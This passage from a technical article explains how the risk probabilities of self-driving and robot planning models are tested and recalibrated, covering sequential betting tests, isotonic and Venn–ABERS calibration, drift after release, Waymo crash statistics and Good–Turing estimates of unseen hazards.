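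If the model is right, the expected multiplier is $p_i\frac{q_i}{p_i}+(1-p_i)\frac{1-q_i}{1-p_i}=1$, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the sceptic *ever* reaches 20 units is then at most 5%. The company can therefore check as often as it likes and reject the model when the money reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a correct model.

For rare events, the calculation is simple. Suppose the sceptic always bets that the true risk is twice the prediction. Each hazard doubles the money, and each ordinary scene shrinks it by a factor of about $e^{-p_i}$. After $O$ hazards, when the model expected $E$, the sceptic has

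$$2^{O}e^{-E}$$

On the invented log, the halving model expected 50 hazards and 100 occurred, so the sceptic ends with about 240 million units. The alarm would have come much earlier, because the sceptic's money typically reaches 20 units after about 16 hazards when the true risk is twice the prediction.

Continuous checking raises the threshold for rejecting the model. When the model has predicted 10 hazards, the sceptic must observe 19 to reject it, compared with 16 in a single planned test. When it has predicted one, the sceptic must observe six instead of four.

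A bet on a doubled risk also misses smaller errors. If the true risk is less than about 1.44 times the prediction, the sceptic loses money in the long run. The sceptic can cover more possibilities by dividing the initial stake among several bets, for example that the risk is 0.5, 1.25, 1.5, 2 or 4 times the prediction. The average of several e-values is also an e-value.

Henzi and colleagues learn the alternative from data. For a fixed dataset, the practical version of their test estimates the true frequencies by isotonic regression on one part of the data and uses those estimates to bet on the rest. In 1,000 simulations with a calibrated model, it rejected the model at most 1% of the time, while the ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected it between 4.5% and 6.2% of the time. But it also had less power to detect miscalibrated models. With only a few hazards to learn from, a simple bet fixed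 in advance is probably better.

The betting test allows outcomes to depend on earlier ones, but only if each prediction is right given everything that has already happened. Overlapping frames break this condition because once a crash has made one frame positive, the next is almost certain to be positive too, whatever the model predicted. If the sceptic bet on all 30 frames before a single crash, the money would double 30 times and reach about a billion units. The tester therefore has to bet on non-overlapping scenes and wait for each outcome before placing the next bet. A storm that causes several crashes in one evening can also trigger the alarm because the model's predictions were too low that evening, even if they were right on average over the year.

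## Recalibrating a model and keeping it calibrated

A model that fails these tests may still rank scenes well by risk. If so, the developer can often correct its probabilities without retraining it, by fitting a function that turns the model's score $s$ into a probability $p$ that matches observed frequencies. The fit needs outcomes from data the model did not train on, because a network's scores usually match outcomes better on its training data than on new driving.

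The usual recalibration functions never reverse the order of two scores, so they can't improve a poor ranking. They also can't separate two scenes that have the same score.

### Logistic and temperature scaling

Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, starts from the log-odds of the score, $\ell=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and fits two numbers by minimizing log loss:

$$p=\sigma(a\ell+c),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

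The constant $c$ raises or lowers every risk, and the slope $a$ spreads the risks out or pulls them together. When hazards are rare, the formula is approximately $p=e^{c}s^{a}$, which is a straight line on a reliability diagram with logarithmic axes. The model that halves every risk needs $a=1$ and $c=\ln 2$. The prior correction for discarded scenes has the same form with $a=1$, but the developer knows $c$ from the sampling and doesn't estimate it from outcomes.

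Temperature scaling has a single parameter, $T$:

$$p=\sigma(\ell/T)$$

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and moves all other scores either towards 0.5 or away from it. This makes it a poor choice for crash probabilities, which are far below 0.5. For example, a temperature of 2 turns a risk of 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 317.

The table shows the difference for the model that assigns risks of 5 or 55 per million in the invented log. It lists the model's risks per million after each function has been fitted to the log's 100 hazards.

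| Function | Low score | High score | Hazards predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 55 | 100 |
| Temperature, $T=1.007$ | 5.4 | 59 | 108 |
| Logistic, $a=0.34$, $c=-7.5$ | 8.9 | 20 | 100 |
| Observed frequency | 8.9 | 20 | 100 |

Temperature scaling hardly changes the model, and the total gets worse. Logistic recalibration fits exactly here because two parameters can always match two scores, but the model still predicts 20 hazards at night, when 60 occurred. The developer can fix this by adding a separate constant for night scenes.

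*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes temperature scaling as highly effective for classification networks and recommends choosing $T$ by directly minimizing the expected calibration error (ECE). Minimizing ECE would be a mistake when hazards are rare, because ECE responds little to them. Log loss is a safer target.

The number of hazards, $k$, determines how precisely the developer can estimate the two logistic parameters. If the slope is fixed, the 95% interval for the overall level extends by a factor of about $e^{1.96/\sqrt k}$ in each direction, which is 1.9 for 10 hazards and 1.2 for 100. The standard error of the slope is about $1/(d\sqrt k)$, where $d$ is the standard deviation of the hazards' log-odds scores. With $d=1$, it is 0.32 for 10 hazards and 0.10 for 100. Ten hazards are therefore enough to estimate the level to within a factor of two, but estimating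 the slope well takes about 50 to 100.

Logistic recalibration fails in the rare tail because it extrapolates. If most of the recorded hazards had scores above 1 in 10,000, the corrected risk at 1 in 10 million depends on a straight line that nobody has checked in that range. An error of 0.2 in the line's slope changes the probability by a factor of about four over those three powers of ten.

### Beta calibration

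Beta calibration adds a third parameter:

$$p=\sigma\big(a\ln s+b\ln(1-s)+c\big)$$

When $b=-a$, this is logistic recalibration. Otherwise, the curve can bend differently near 0 and near 1, which helps when a model is overconfident at only one end.

For small scores, $\ln(1-s)$ is almost zero, so $b$ has almost no effect and the formula again reduces to $e^{c}s^{a}$. Beta calibration therefore needs as many hazards as logistic recalibration to calibrate the tail, and it extrapolates there in the same way. It also needs scenes with high scores, some hazardous and some not, to estimate $b$. If every score in the log is below 0.01, the data barely constrain $b$, and a scene that scores 0.9 on the road could get almost any probability.

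### Isotonic regression and the zero problem

Isotonic regression, which the CORP diagrams use, assumes no formula for the curve. It finds the function that never falls as the score rises and comes closest to the outcomes:

$$\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \sum_i\big(f(s_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

The result is a step function in which each step's height is its number of hazards divided by its number of scenes. This function also minimizes log loss. The height of a step with 10 hazards is uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in each direction. Ten such steps require 100 hazards, and the algorithm doesn't divide hazards evenly among steps.

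The bottom step is dangerous because scenes that score below the lowest-scoring recorded hazard get a probability of exactly zero, as in the CORP diagrams. A single hazard in such a scene makes the log loss infinite. If future hazards resemble the $k$ recorded ones, the next hazard is equally likely to take any of the $k+1$ places in the ranking, so it has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of scoring lower than all of them. With 100 recorded hazards, about 1% of future hazards will happen in scenes to which the recalibrated model assigns zero probability, and with 10, about 9% will.

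*Beyond ECE* (2026) reports the same problem at both ends of the scale on 15 datasets classified with boosted trees. By the paper's own measure of overconfidence, the raw probabilities were risky on 6 datasets. Platt scaling reduced that number to 3, but isotonic regression increased it to 11, even though isotonic regression is effective at reducing ECE. The increase occurs because isotonic regression assigns a probability of exactly 1 or 0 to a top or bottom step that contains only one class.

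A simple remedy is to merge the lowest steps until the bottom one contains at least five or ten hazards. The lowest risk the model can output is then a frequency the developer has observed.

### Venn–ABERS

Venn–ABERS prediction handles the same problem by fitting the staircase twice for each new scene, with that scene added to the calibration data first as an ordinary scene and then as a hazard. The two fits give the new scene two probabilities, $p_0$ and $p_1$. A wide gap between them means the calibration data contain little information about scores near the new scene's.

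If a new scene scores lower than every recorded hazard, and a million ordinary scenes score between it and the lowest-scoring hazard, isotonic regression gives it a risk of zero. Venn–ABERS gives an interval from zero to at most 1 per million, because it calculates the upper end by counting the new scene as a hazard alongside those million ordinary scenes.

A planner that needs a single number can use

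$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

When both probabilities are tiny, the denominator is almost 1 and the result is almost $p_1$, the higher of the two. This is roughly what the developer would get by adding one imaginary hazard to the step. The extra hazard makes the estimated risk about 10% too high on a step with 10 hazards and doubles it on a step with one. Venn–ABERS needs as many hazards as isotonic regression to give a precise estimate, but with too few it errs by overestimating the risk.

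It also guarantees that, if the scenes are exchangeable, whichever of the two probabilities was fitted with the correct label is calibrated, but the correct label is unknown until the outcome is observed.

### Predicting lane changes

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) compares isotonic regression, beta calibration and Venn–ABERS on a model that predicts whether another driver will change lanes within a set time, four seconds by default. The data came from drone recordings of about 45,000 km of motorway driving, all by day and in sunny weather. One version of the model describes traffic with a mixture of normal distributions and the other uses boosted trees. Both combine evidence from successive video frames.

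| Recalibration | ECE, normal mixture | ECE, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 0.056 |
| Beta | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Venn–ABERS | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| Isotonic | 0.036 | 0.022 |

All three methods improved calibration, and none changed accuracy by as much as one percentage point. The boosted trees had a larger error than the averages suggest when the raw probability was between 0.2 and 0.4, where lane changes were much more common than predicted.

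Kılınç and colleagues trained on balanced data and appear to have tested on balanced data too, so their recalibrated probabilities do not apply to a real motorway until the developer applies the prior correction. For example, if a lane change follows 1 in 20 moments on the motorway, a recalibrated probability of 0.5 from evenly balanced data corresponds to about 5%. The researchers also note that the Venn–ABERS guarantee doesn't hold for their data because successive frames of the same car are not independent.

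Isotonic regression's win may also depend on the measure. The study's only calibration measure is ECE, which barely penalizes wrongly predicting a probability of zero. In *When to Act* (2026), where a model predicts what a person is about to do so that a robot can help, temperature scaling had a better ECE than Platt scaling (0.071 against 0.085), but Platt scaling had a better log loss and Brier score.

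### Forecasts of where road users will go

A planner checks for collisions using forecasts of other road users' motion, and these forecasts are harder to recalibrate. The lane-change paper cites a multimodal prediction model by Ozkan and colleagues, for which temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 0.043 to 0.038.

*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) recalibrates a pedestrian forecaster that predicts several possible paths, each with a weight and a region of uncertainty around it. The method sets aside 10% of the data, separate from the training and test data, and uses it to rescale the regions at each future time step so that the recorded paths become as likely as possible. It doesn't change the weights. If the forecaster gives a 5% weight to the path that leads into the road, and pedestrians take that path 10% of the time, the weight will still be 5% after recalibration.

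Li and colleagues measured the calibration error at each stage of CoSel, the simulated planner whose predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed frequency of 0.24. When the car used both its own detections and those of a roadside sensor, the error was 0.008 for the weights of the possible paths and 0.026 for the probability that a detected road user exists, but 0.073 for the collision risk that the planner calculates from them. Inputs that each look well calibrated can therefore produce a risk that isn't. For example, the planner treats road users as independent, and neither of the first two measurements tests that assumption.

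CoSel's errors at high and low risk go in opposite directions. Predicted risks of 0.65 and 0.75 corresponded to observed frequencies of 0.46 and 0.57, so the planner overstates risk there as well. But when the car used only its own detections, 7.1% of the trajectories with a predicted risk of exactly zero hit somebody. Adding the roadside sensor reduced this to 2.9%. In a separate comparison that gave the planner the true future paths, it was still 1.8%. (These were test trajectories at constant speed, 15 for every recorded moment, so 7.1% is not the planner's own crash rate.)

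Logistic, temperature and beta recalibration can't raise a score of zero, because its log-odds are minus infinity. Isotonic regression could map zero to 7.1%, which would be right on average, but it would give the same 7.1% to an empty road and to a road where a parked van hides a child. The car needs information that its score doesn't contain, from another sensor or a model of who might be hidden.

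How much this matters depends on what the car's own sensors can detect. In Li and colleagues' 85 main test routes, the predicted risk rose above zero at some point in the three seconds before each of the 31 collisions with other road users. In a separate set of staged emergencies, they removed pedestrians from the car's own sensor data, so that only the roadside sensor reported them. The predicted risk then stayed at zero for the full three seconds before 5 of the 19 collisions.

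A similar pattern appears in *EGT* (2026), whose model predicts whether a simulated vehicle will successfully follow a planned path. Among the paths rated least likely to succeed, the average prediction was 6.6%, but 21.3% succeeded (95% interval 12.9% to 33.1%). The model was slightly too optimistic about paths it rated certain to succeed. Both systems overestimate high risks and underestimate the low risks that a vehicle faces most of the time.

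### Object detectors

Detection expected calibration error (ECE), the usual calibration measure for detectors, doesn't count missed pedestrians. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) explains that it compares a detector's confidence with its precision, the share of its detections that are correct. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians can therefore still get a perfect score if its confidence matches its precision.

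According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), detectors are also generally worse calibrated at the edges of an image than in the middle, and recalibrating by position and box size works better over a wider area than a single correction. Calibration at the edges matters for driving because a person stepping off the pavement tends to appear there first.

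Some researchers prefer to add a penalty for miscalibrated confidence during training. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection, cites a systematic comparison which found that well-designed recalibration after training can do better. Recalibration is also convenient for developers because they can refit a small function instead of a whole detector.

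### A robot with a 1.6% event rate

Most of these tests involve events far more common than crashes. *TRACE* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers a rarer event, collisions in a simulation where a robot follows a person through a building. A small network scores the risk of a collision. A collision followed within 20 steps in 1.6% of cases, but the average score was between 0.36 and 0.39. The network ranked cases well by risk (ROC-AUC 0.81), but its scores were poorly calibrated (ECE 0.364).

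A small part of this gap comes from the training labels, which marked every step of an episode as hazardous if it ended in a collision, not only the last 20 steps. But only 4.9% of the validation examples were hazardous by that definition, so the scores were much too high under either definition.

Lyu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on one run of the robot and applied it to four others. The ECE fell to between 0.0005 and 0.0016, and the Brier score fell from 0.200 to about 0.015. A constant forecast of 1.6% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.0157, so most of the improvement comes from getting the average forecast right. The four test runs also used the same 1,380 episodes as the first, with the same buildings and people, so they don't show that the fitted function would work in a new building.

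The robot slows down when its raw score exceeds 0.868. The recalibration function converts that score to a risk of 11%, rather than the 87% it would mean if read as a probability. Lyu and colleagues kept the raw threshold because they had chosen it based on how often the robot slowed down and how many collisions that prevented.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the true one, but it doesn't change the model's own probabilities. For example, a model might forecast where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. The developer collects 99 recorded pedestrians that the model has not trained on, measures how far each forecast was from the true position, and sorts the errors. The 95th smallest error becomes the radius of a circle around each new forecast. The next pedestrian's error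 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the circle contains the true position with a probability of at least 95%.

The proof works for any forecaster, however bad, and assumes only exchangeability. But the 95% is an average over all pedestrians. If 90% of them walk straight on and the circle contains 99% of those, it can contain as few as 59% of the people who turn into the road and still meet the guarantee.

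For a yes-or-no hazard, the average guarantee is almost useless. In the invented log, 99,999 of 100,000 scenes have no hazard, so a system that always answers "no hazard" satisfies a 95% guarantee without using a model.

The method is more useful when applied to hazards alone. With 100 recorded hazards, the developer sets the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest hazard score. A new hazard scores below this threshold with a probability of 5 in 101, so the alarm misses at most 5% of hazards on average. A 5% limit requires at least 19 recorded hazards, and a 1% limit requires at least 99.

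This is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. For any one set of 100 hazards, the true miss rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.9%. The misses may also be concentrated in one condition. If the five lowest-scoring recorded hazards all happened by day, the alarm could miss about an eighth of daytime hazards and hardly any at night.

Neither version corrects the individual probabilities. The alarm threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by 100 would leave the alarms and the guarantee unchanged.

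The guarantee also requires new scenes to resemble the calibration scenes. Frames from a single encounter violate this assumption, and so does moving to a new city.

### What changes after release

A recalibration function fits the roads, season, sensors and software that produced its data, and a change in any of them can make it wrong. Suppose the company behind the invented log starts running half of its service at night, which raises the base rate from 10 to 17.5 per million. The model that gives every scene 10 per million now understates the risk by 43%, although it matched the old log perfectly. The model that gives 5 per million by day and 30 at night remains right, because the risk within each condition hasn't changed. Calibration within each condition therefore protects against a new mix of conditions, but not against a change in the risk within a condition, such as more dangerous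 night driving in a new city.

A change to the surrounding software can break a risk model even if the model itself is unchanged. Lyu and colleagues describe a code change that altered how one part of their system passed a detected person's position to the risk network. The network's weights stayed the same, but the robot now slowed down on 0.18% of steps instead of 1.5%, and the reduction in collisions was no longer distinguishable from the variation between repeated tests. With the old code restored, the network again reduced the collision rate, by 3.3 percentage points.

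They also replaced the simulator's perfect detections with those of a real detector, then retrained the risk network and reset its threshold. The new network ranked examples almost as well as the old one (ROC-AUC 0.69 against 0.71). But when they ran the robot with and without the new network at the same time, they found no measurable reduction in collisions. So after a change of sensor, checking that the network still ranks examples well isn't enough.

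### Recalibration under unfamiliar faults

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested what happens to recalibrated probabilities when conditions change. They drove a small physical car on an indoor track and used a network to estimate, from one camera image, the probability that the car would still be near the middle of the track up to 50 frames later. They recalibrated these probabilities on normal driving, then introduced four faults: darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. The table gives the average ECE under the faults.

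| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.274 |
| Separate correction for each bin | 0.254 |
| Isotonic | 0.233 |
| Platt | 0.220 |
| Temperature | 0.218 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 0.116 |

The standard methods removed at most a fifth of the error. Those with one or two parameters did slightly better than the more flexible ones, perhaps because a flexible curve also fits details of normal driving that no longer apply. The faults also damaged the ranking, which no recalibration function could have repaired. The average ROC-AUC fell from 0.94 to between 0.68 and 0.77.

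The network's own confidence barely distinguished faulty images from normal ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.54, close to guessing. The reconstruction error, $\rho$, of a second network trained to compress and reconstruct normal images did much better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.83. It rose even for the steering and delay faults, because the car drifted to places where the camera view was unfamiliar.

Mao and colleagues' method averages the predictions for each image and eight slightly altered copies of it, then raises the temperature as the image becomes less familiar. Leaving out a second warning signal that didn't improve the average, the temperature is

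$$T=T_0\,e^{w\rho}$$

where $w$ is fitted on artificially damaged data that exclude the four test faults.

This moves uncertain predictions towards 0.5, which suits the test because the car was safe in 43% to 71% of the frames, depending on the fault. On a public road, however, doubling the temperature for a slightly unfamiliar scene would multiply a predicted crash risk of 1 in 100,000 by more than 300, and the car would probably stop. A version for rare hazards could instead add $w\rho$ to the log-odds, so that the predicted risk in unfamiliar scenes is, say, three times higher. Fitting $w$ would require recorded hazards from unfamiliar scenes, which are the hardest data to collect.

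### Detecting drift and choosing a repair

A company can look for such changes as follows:

1. Before release, freeze the model, the recalibration function and the definition of the hazard. Record the distribution of inputs and scores in each broad condition.
2. Every day, compare the new inputs and scores with that record. This needs no hazards, so it can reveal a fault like the robot's within hours. Include a measure of unfamiliarity, because the scores alone may look normal.
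3. Compare the numbers of near misses and hazards with the predicted numbers in each condition, using a sequential test that allows repeated checks.
4. If there is an alarm, first rule out a change in the labels, such as a new reporting threshold.
5. If the change is real, fit the logistic slope and constant to data recorded since it happened, and use them to choose a repair.
6. Test the repaired model on data recorded after the repair.

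Suppose a model predicts 40 hazards in a new city, 20 among its low scores and 20 among its high scores, but 80 occur. If 40 occur in each group, the ranking and spread are still right and only the base rate has changed. The developer keeps the slope at 1 and sets $c$ to the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio, $\ln 2$, which doubles every small risk.

If there were 65 hazards among the low scores and 15 among the high ones, the total would be the same, but doubling would be wrong because it would predict 40 in each group. The developer should then refit the slope as well. If scenes with high scores are no more dangerous than those with low scores, the model no longer ranks scenes by danger and needs retraining.

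With few hazards, the data can't support this choice. If the model predicted 5 hazards and 10 occurred, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted hazards runs from 0.96 to 3.7, and the slope can't be estimated with any useful precision. It is then better to adjust only the base rate, and to use pooling to pull the adjustment towards those for similar cities. A new sensor or major software update, however, is a specific reason to expect a new slope. Where possible, the developer can replay old recordings through the new system to get new scores for hazards whose outcomes are already known. This works for a change in perception, but if the car would have driven differently, the recorded outcome may no longer apply.

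### Keeping data for a fresh test

Any recalibration function looks good when tested on the hazards used to fit it. The logistic fit to the 5-or-55 model matches the invented log perfectly, but it would have done so even if the hazards had been spread randomly among the scores.

Developers should split the data by whole trips, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Mao and colleagues divided their 25 drives this way, using 68% of the data for training, 16% for recalibration and 16% for testing. Lyu and colleagues assigned each episode to training or validation with a fixed calculation on its identifier. A fixed rule keeps each trip in the same set for every later version of the model, so a test trip never ends up in the training data.

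When hazards are rare, splitting the data leaves few of them for fitting and few for testing. If the developer sets aside 50 of the 100 hazards for testing and the model predicts exactly 50, the interval for the observed-to-expected ratio still runs from 0.74 to 1.32. Cross-fitting uses all 100 hazards for testing, without testing any function on hazards used to fit it. The developer divides the trips into five parts, fits the recalibration function on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. The developer can then fit the final function to all the data.

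If all the trips took place in summer, cross-fitting can't show whether the recalibration function will stay calibrated in winter. To test that, the developer needs later data, with enough scenes for the model to predict about 10 hazards in total. A test of that size has an 84% chance of detecting that the true rate is twice the predicted one. If the new city's rate is, say, 20 hazards per million scenes, the test takes 500,000 scenes, or a little over 400 hours of driving. If the model fails and the developer refits it on those scenes, the next test needs another 400 hours of driving, because the first set has become calibration data.

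## How much data is needed, and from which conditions

Four hundred hours of driving can test a model of a hazard that occurs 20 times per million scenes. Crashes with serious injuries are thousands of times rarer, so a fleet can drive a long way without having one. The developer then has to work out how much it can conclude from having had no such crashes, and which roads and weather that conclusion applies to.

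### The rule of three

Suppose that crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million miles without a crash, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per million. (The limit of 3.7 events for an empty bin, used earlier, belongs to a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. The rule of three leaves the whole 5% at the upper end.)

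*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8}) \approx 275$ million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. If the fleet's fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing the improvement takes about 5 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 43 fatalities and human drivers about 54.

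Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive such distances, so test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Waymo has since driven nearly the shorter distance, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But it needed a working robotaxi service to do so, so its record does not contradict their conclusion about testing before release. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers even this mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison.

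### Waymo's three serious crashes

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. If human drivers would have had $E$ such crashes, then $0.9482E\approx55$, so $E\approx58$ and Waymo had 3. Over 271.3 million miles, 58 crashes is 0.21 per million, which matches Waymo's published human benchmark. The percentages for individual cities imply that one of the three crashes was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

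For a count of three crashes, the 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the upper end is 85% below the human benchmark, which Waymo has not corrected for under-reporting. The evidence is weaker in cities where Waymo has driven less. The upper limits in this table are one-sided, like the limit given by the rule of three.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
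|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

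The total could also rise, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. A higher total would hardly change the conclusion, since even six crashes would leave the upper end of the interval at 0.05 per million.

However, these data measure only a fleet's crash rate. Testing a risk model's calibration also requires the probabilities it predicted during those miles, which Waymo does not publish. A badly calibrated model could still produce an excellent crash record, for example by overstating every risk and making the car drive more cautiously than necessary. Even with the predictions, a calibration test based on three crashes would have very little statistical power.

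The figures also combine many software releases. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), road tests support a reliability claim only for the software version that did the driving. By the rule of three, a single version needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate is below 0.21 per million. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so a version could cover that distance in weeks, but a company with 50 cars would probably replace its software before they had driven that far.

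### Why total mileage is not coverage

If a condition makes up 0.1% of Waymo's miles, the cars have driven about 0.27 million miles in it. If they had no serious crashes in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the serious-crash rate of $3/0.27$, or about 11 per million miles. That limit is about 50 times the human benchmark, so the absence of serious crashes is almost no evidence of how safe the cars are in that condition.

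Suppose the true rate of serious crashes for Waymo's vehicles in this condition is 5 per million miles, 24 times the benchmark. Waymo would expect 1.4 serious crashes in the miles they have driven in it, and would have a 26% chance of seeing none. The condition would add only 0.005 per million to the fleet's average, too little to notice. But if the company expanded to a region where the same condition makes up 10% of the driving, the condition would add 0.5 per million, and the fleet would become more dangerous than human drivers.

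Showing that a vehicle meets the benchmark in a given condition takes 14 million crash-free miles in that condition. Waymo's total mileage is enough only for conditions that make up at least 5% of its driving. For a condition that makes up 0.1%, Waymo would need 14 billion miles of ordinary driving, or would have to deliberately collect data in that condition.

The human benchmark should also vary with driving conditions. Waymo notes that crash rates are higher late at night, but it cannot adjust for this because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Its benchmark excludes motorways, and none of its cities gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't cover motorway driving or driving in snow. *CUBICS* (2026), which estimates how well a car's learned components perform in different situations, points out that reliability engineers have long modelled failure rates as a function of operating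 conditions.

### Estimating the share of unseen hazards

Some hazards will not be on anyone's list of conditions. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the hazards that have appeared exactly once to estimate the probability of meeting a new one. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 hazardous encounters into types, and 50 of the types occur only once. If $N_1$ is the number of such types and $n$ the number of encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about

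$$\hat M_0=\frac{N_1}{n}=\frac{50}{1{,}000}=5\%$$

We can estimate the chance that the next encounter on the road will be of a new type by picking one of the 1,000 recorded encounters at random and treating it as the next one. Its type is missing from the other 999 only if that type occurred once, which is true of 50 of the 1,000 encounters, so the estimated chance is 50 in 1,000.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about $0.62/n$, whatever the true frequencies. With 1,000 encounters, the typical error is therefore at most 2.5 percentage points, which is accurate enough to distinguish 5% from 20% but not 0.1% from 0.01%.

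One example of a hazard is rarely enough to estimate its risk. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from types with no examples to types with fewer than a chosen number. By the same removal argument, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a type seen $r$ times so far is about $(r+1)N_{r+1}/n$. If 20 types occurred twice, the chance that the next encounter is of a type seen once is about $2\times20/1{,}000=4\%$. Adding the 5% for new types gives a chance of about 9% that the developer has at most one example of the next encounter's type.

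The developer can also check the list of types directly by freezing it, collecting new encounters, and counting those that do not fit. If none of 3,000 new encounters is of a new type, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that an encounter is of a new type.

Both methods assume that encounters are independent and that the sample represents the planned driving. If ten encounters come from the same badly marked junction, or if upload triggers detect only familiar hazards, the list looks more complete than it is.

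### How the choice of types changes the answer

The developer also has to decide what counts as a type of hazard. "Animal on the road" might have occurred 40 times in the data, but "deer at night in rain" only once. Defining types more narrowly leaves more of them with a single example, which raises the estimated share of unseen hazards even though the data are the same.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, estimated how many traffic scenarios a dataset needs for a 95% chance of including every category. They trained a neural network to group 9,841 three-second scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, into categories. They then assumed that the data lacked one more category, with a small probability of occurring, and simulated random draws from all the categories,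 including the missing one, to get the estimate.

| Probability of the missing category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The bottom row is essentially the rule of three. A type with a probability of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of appearing, and every other category has appeared long before that. In the top row, the rarest known category sets the requirement. The jump to about 30,000 would be expected if a category contained only one of the 9,841 scenarios, since $3\times9{,}841$ is about 29,500.

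By this measure, the same 9,841 scenarios are more than enough for 64 categories but only a third of the number needed for 128. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. They also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, and the category probabilities therefore differ from those on a real motorway. The 95% applies to a single missing category, so if 100 unknown types each had a probability of 1 in 1,000, about five would still be missing after 3,000 draws.

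A dataset can cover every item on a list of scenarios even if the list omits an important hazard, so full coverage does not show that the list is complete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) collected more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories from highD and reached 100% coverage under certain conditions, but left measuring completeness to future work.

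A developer should therefore calculate the Good–Turing estimate with at least two lists of encounter types, one coarse and one fine. For risk estimation, a type is too broad if its encounters differ greatly in how likely they are to end in a crash.

### The heavy-tail objection

Critics argue that the rarest hazards are so numerous that no amount of driving will find them. In a talk at a NASA workshop on autonomy, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first vehicle's surprises come from 100 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second vehicle's surprises come from 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

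After a billion test miles, each of the two vehicles has had about 1,000 surprises. The first has met every type of surprise it can encounter about 10 times, and its engineers can fix them all. The second has met only 1% of its types, so fixing everything found so far increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million to only 1.01 million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a distribution like the second vehicle's could make it impossible to develop a safe car by driving, failing and fixing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

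The objection is a convincing argument against trying to find and fix every hazard, but it does not invalidate the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type. The first vehicle would probably have no types that occurred only once, so the estimate would be 0%. For the second, about 990 of 1,000 surprises would be of types that occurred only once, so the estimate would be 99%. Both estimates are almost exactly right, and the second shows that the engineers' list of hazards is nearly useless.

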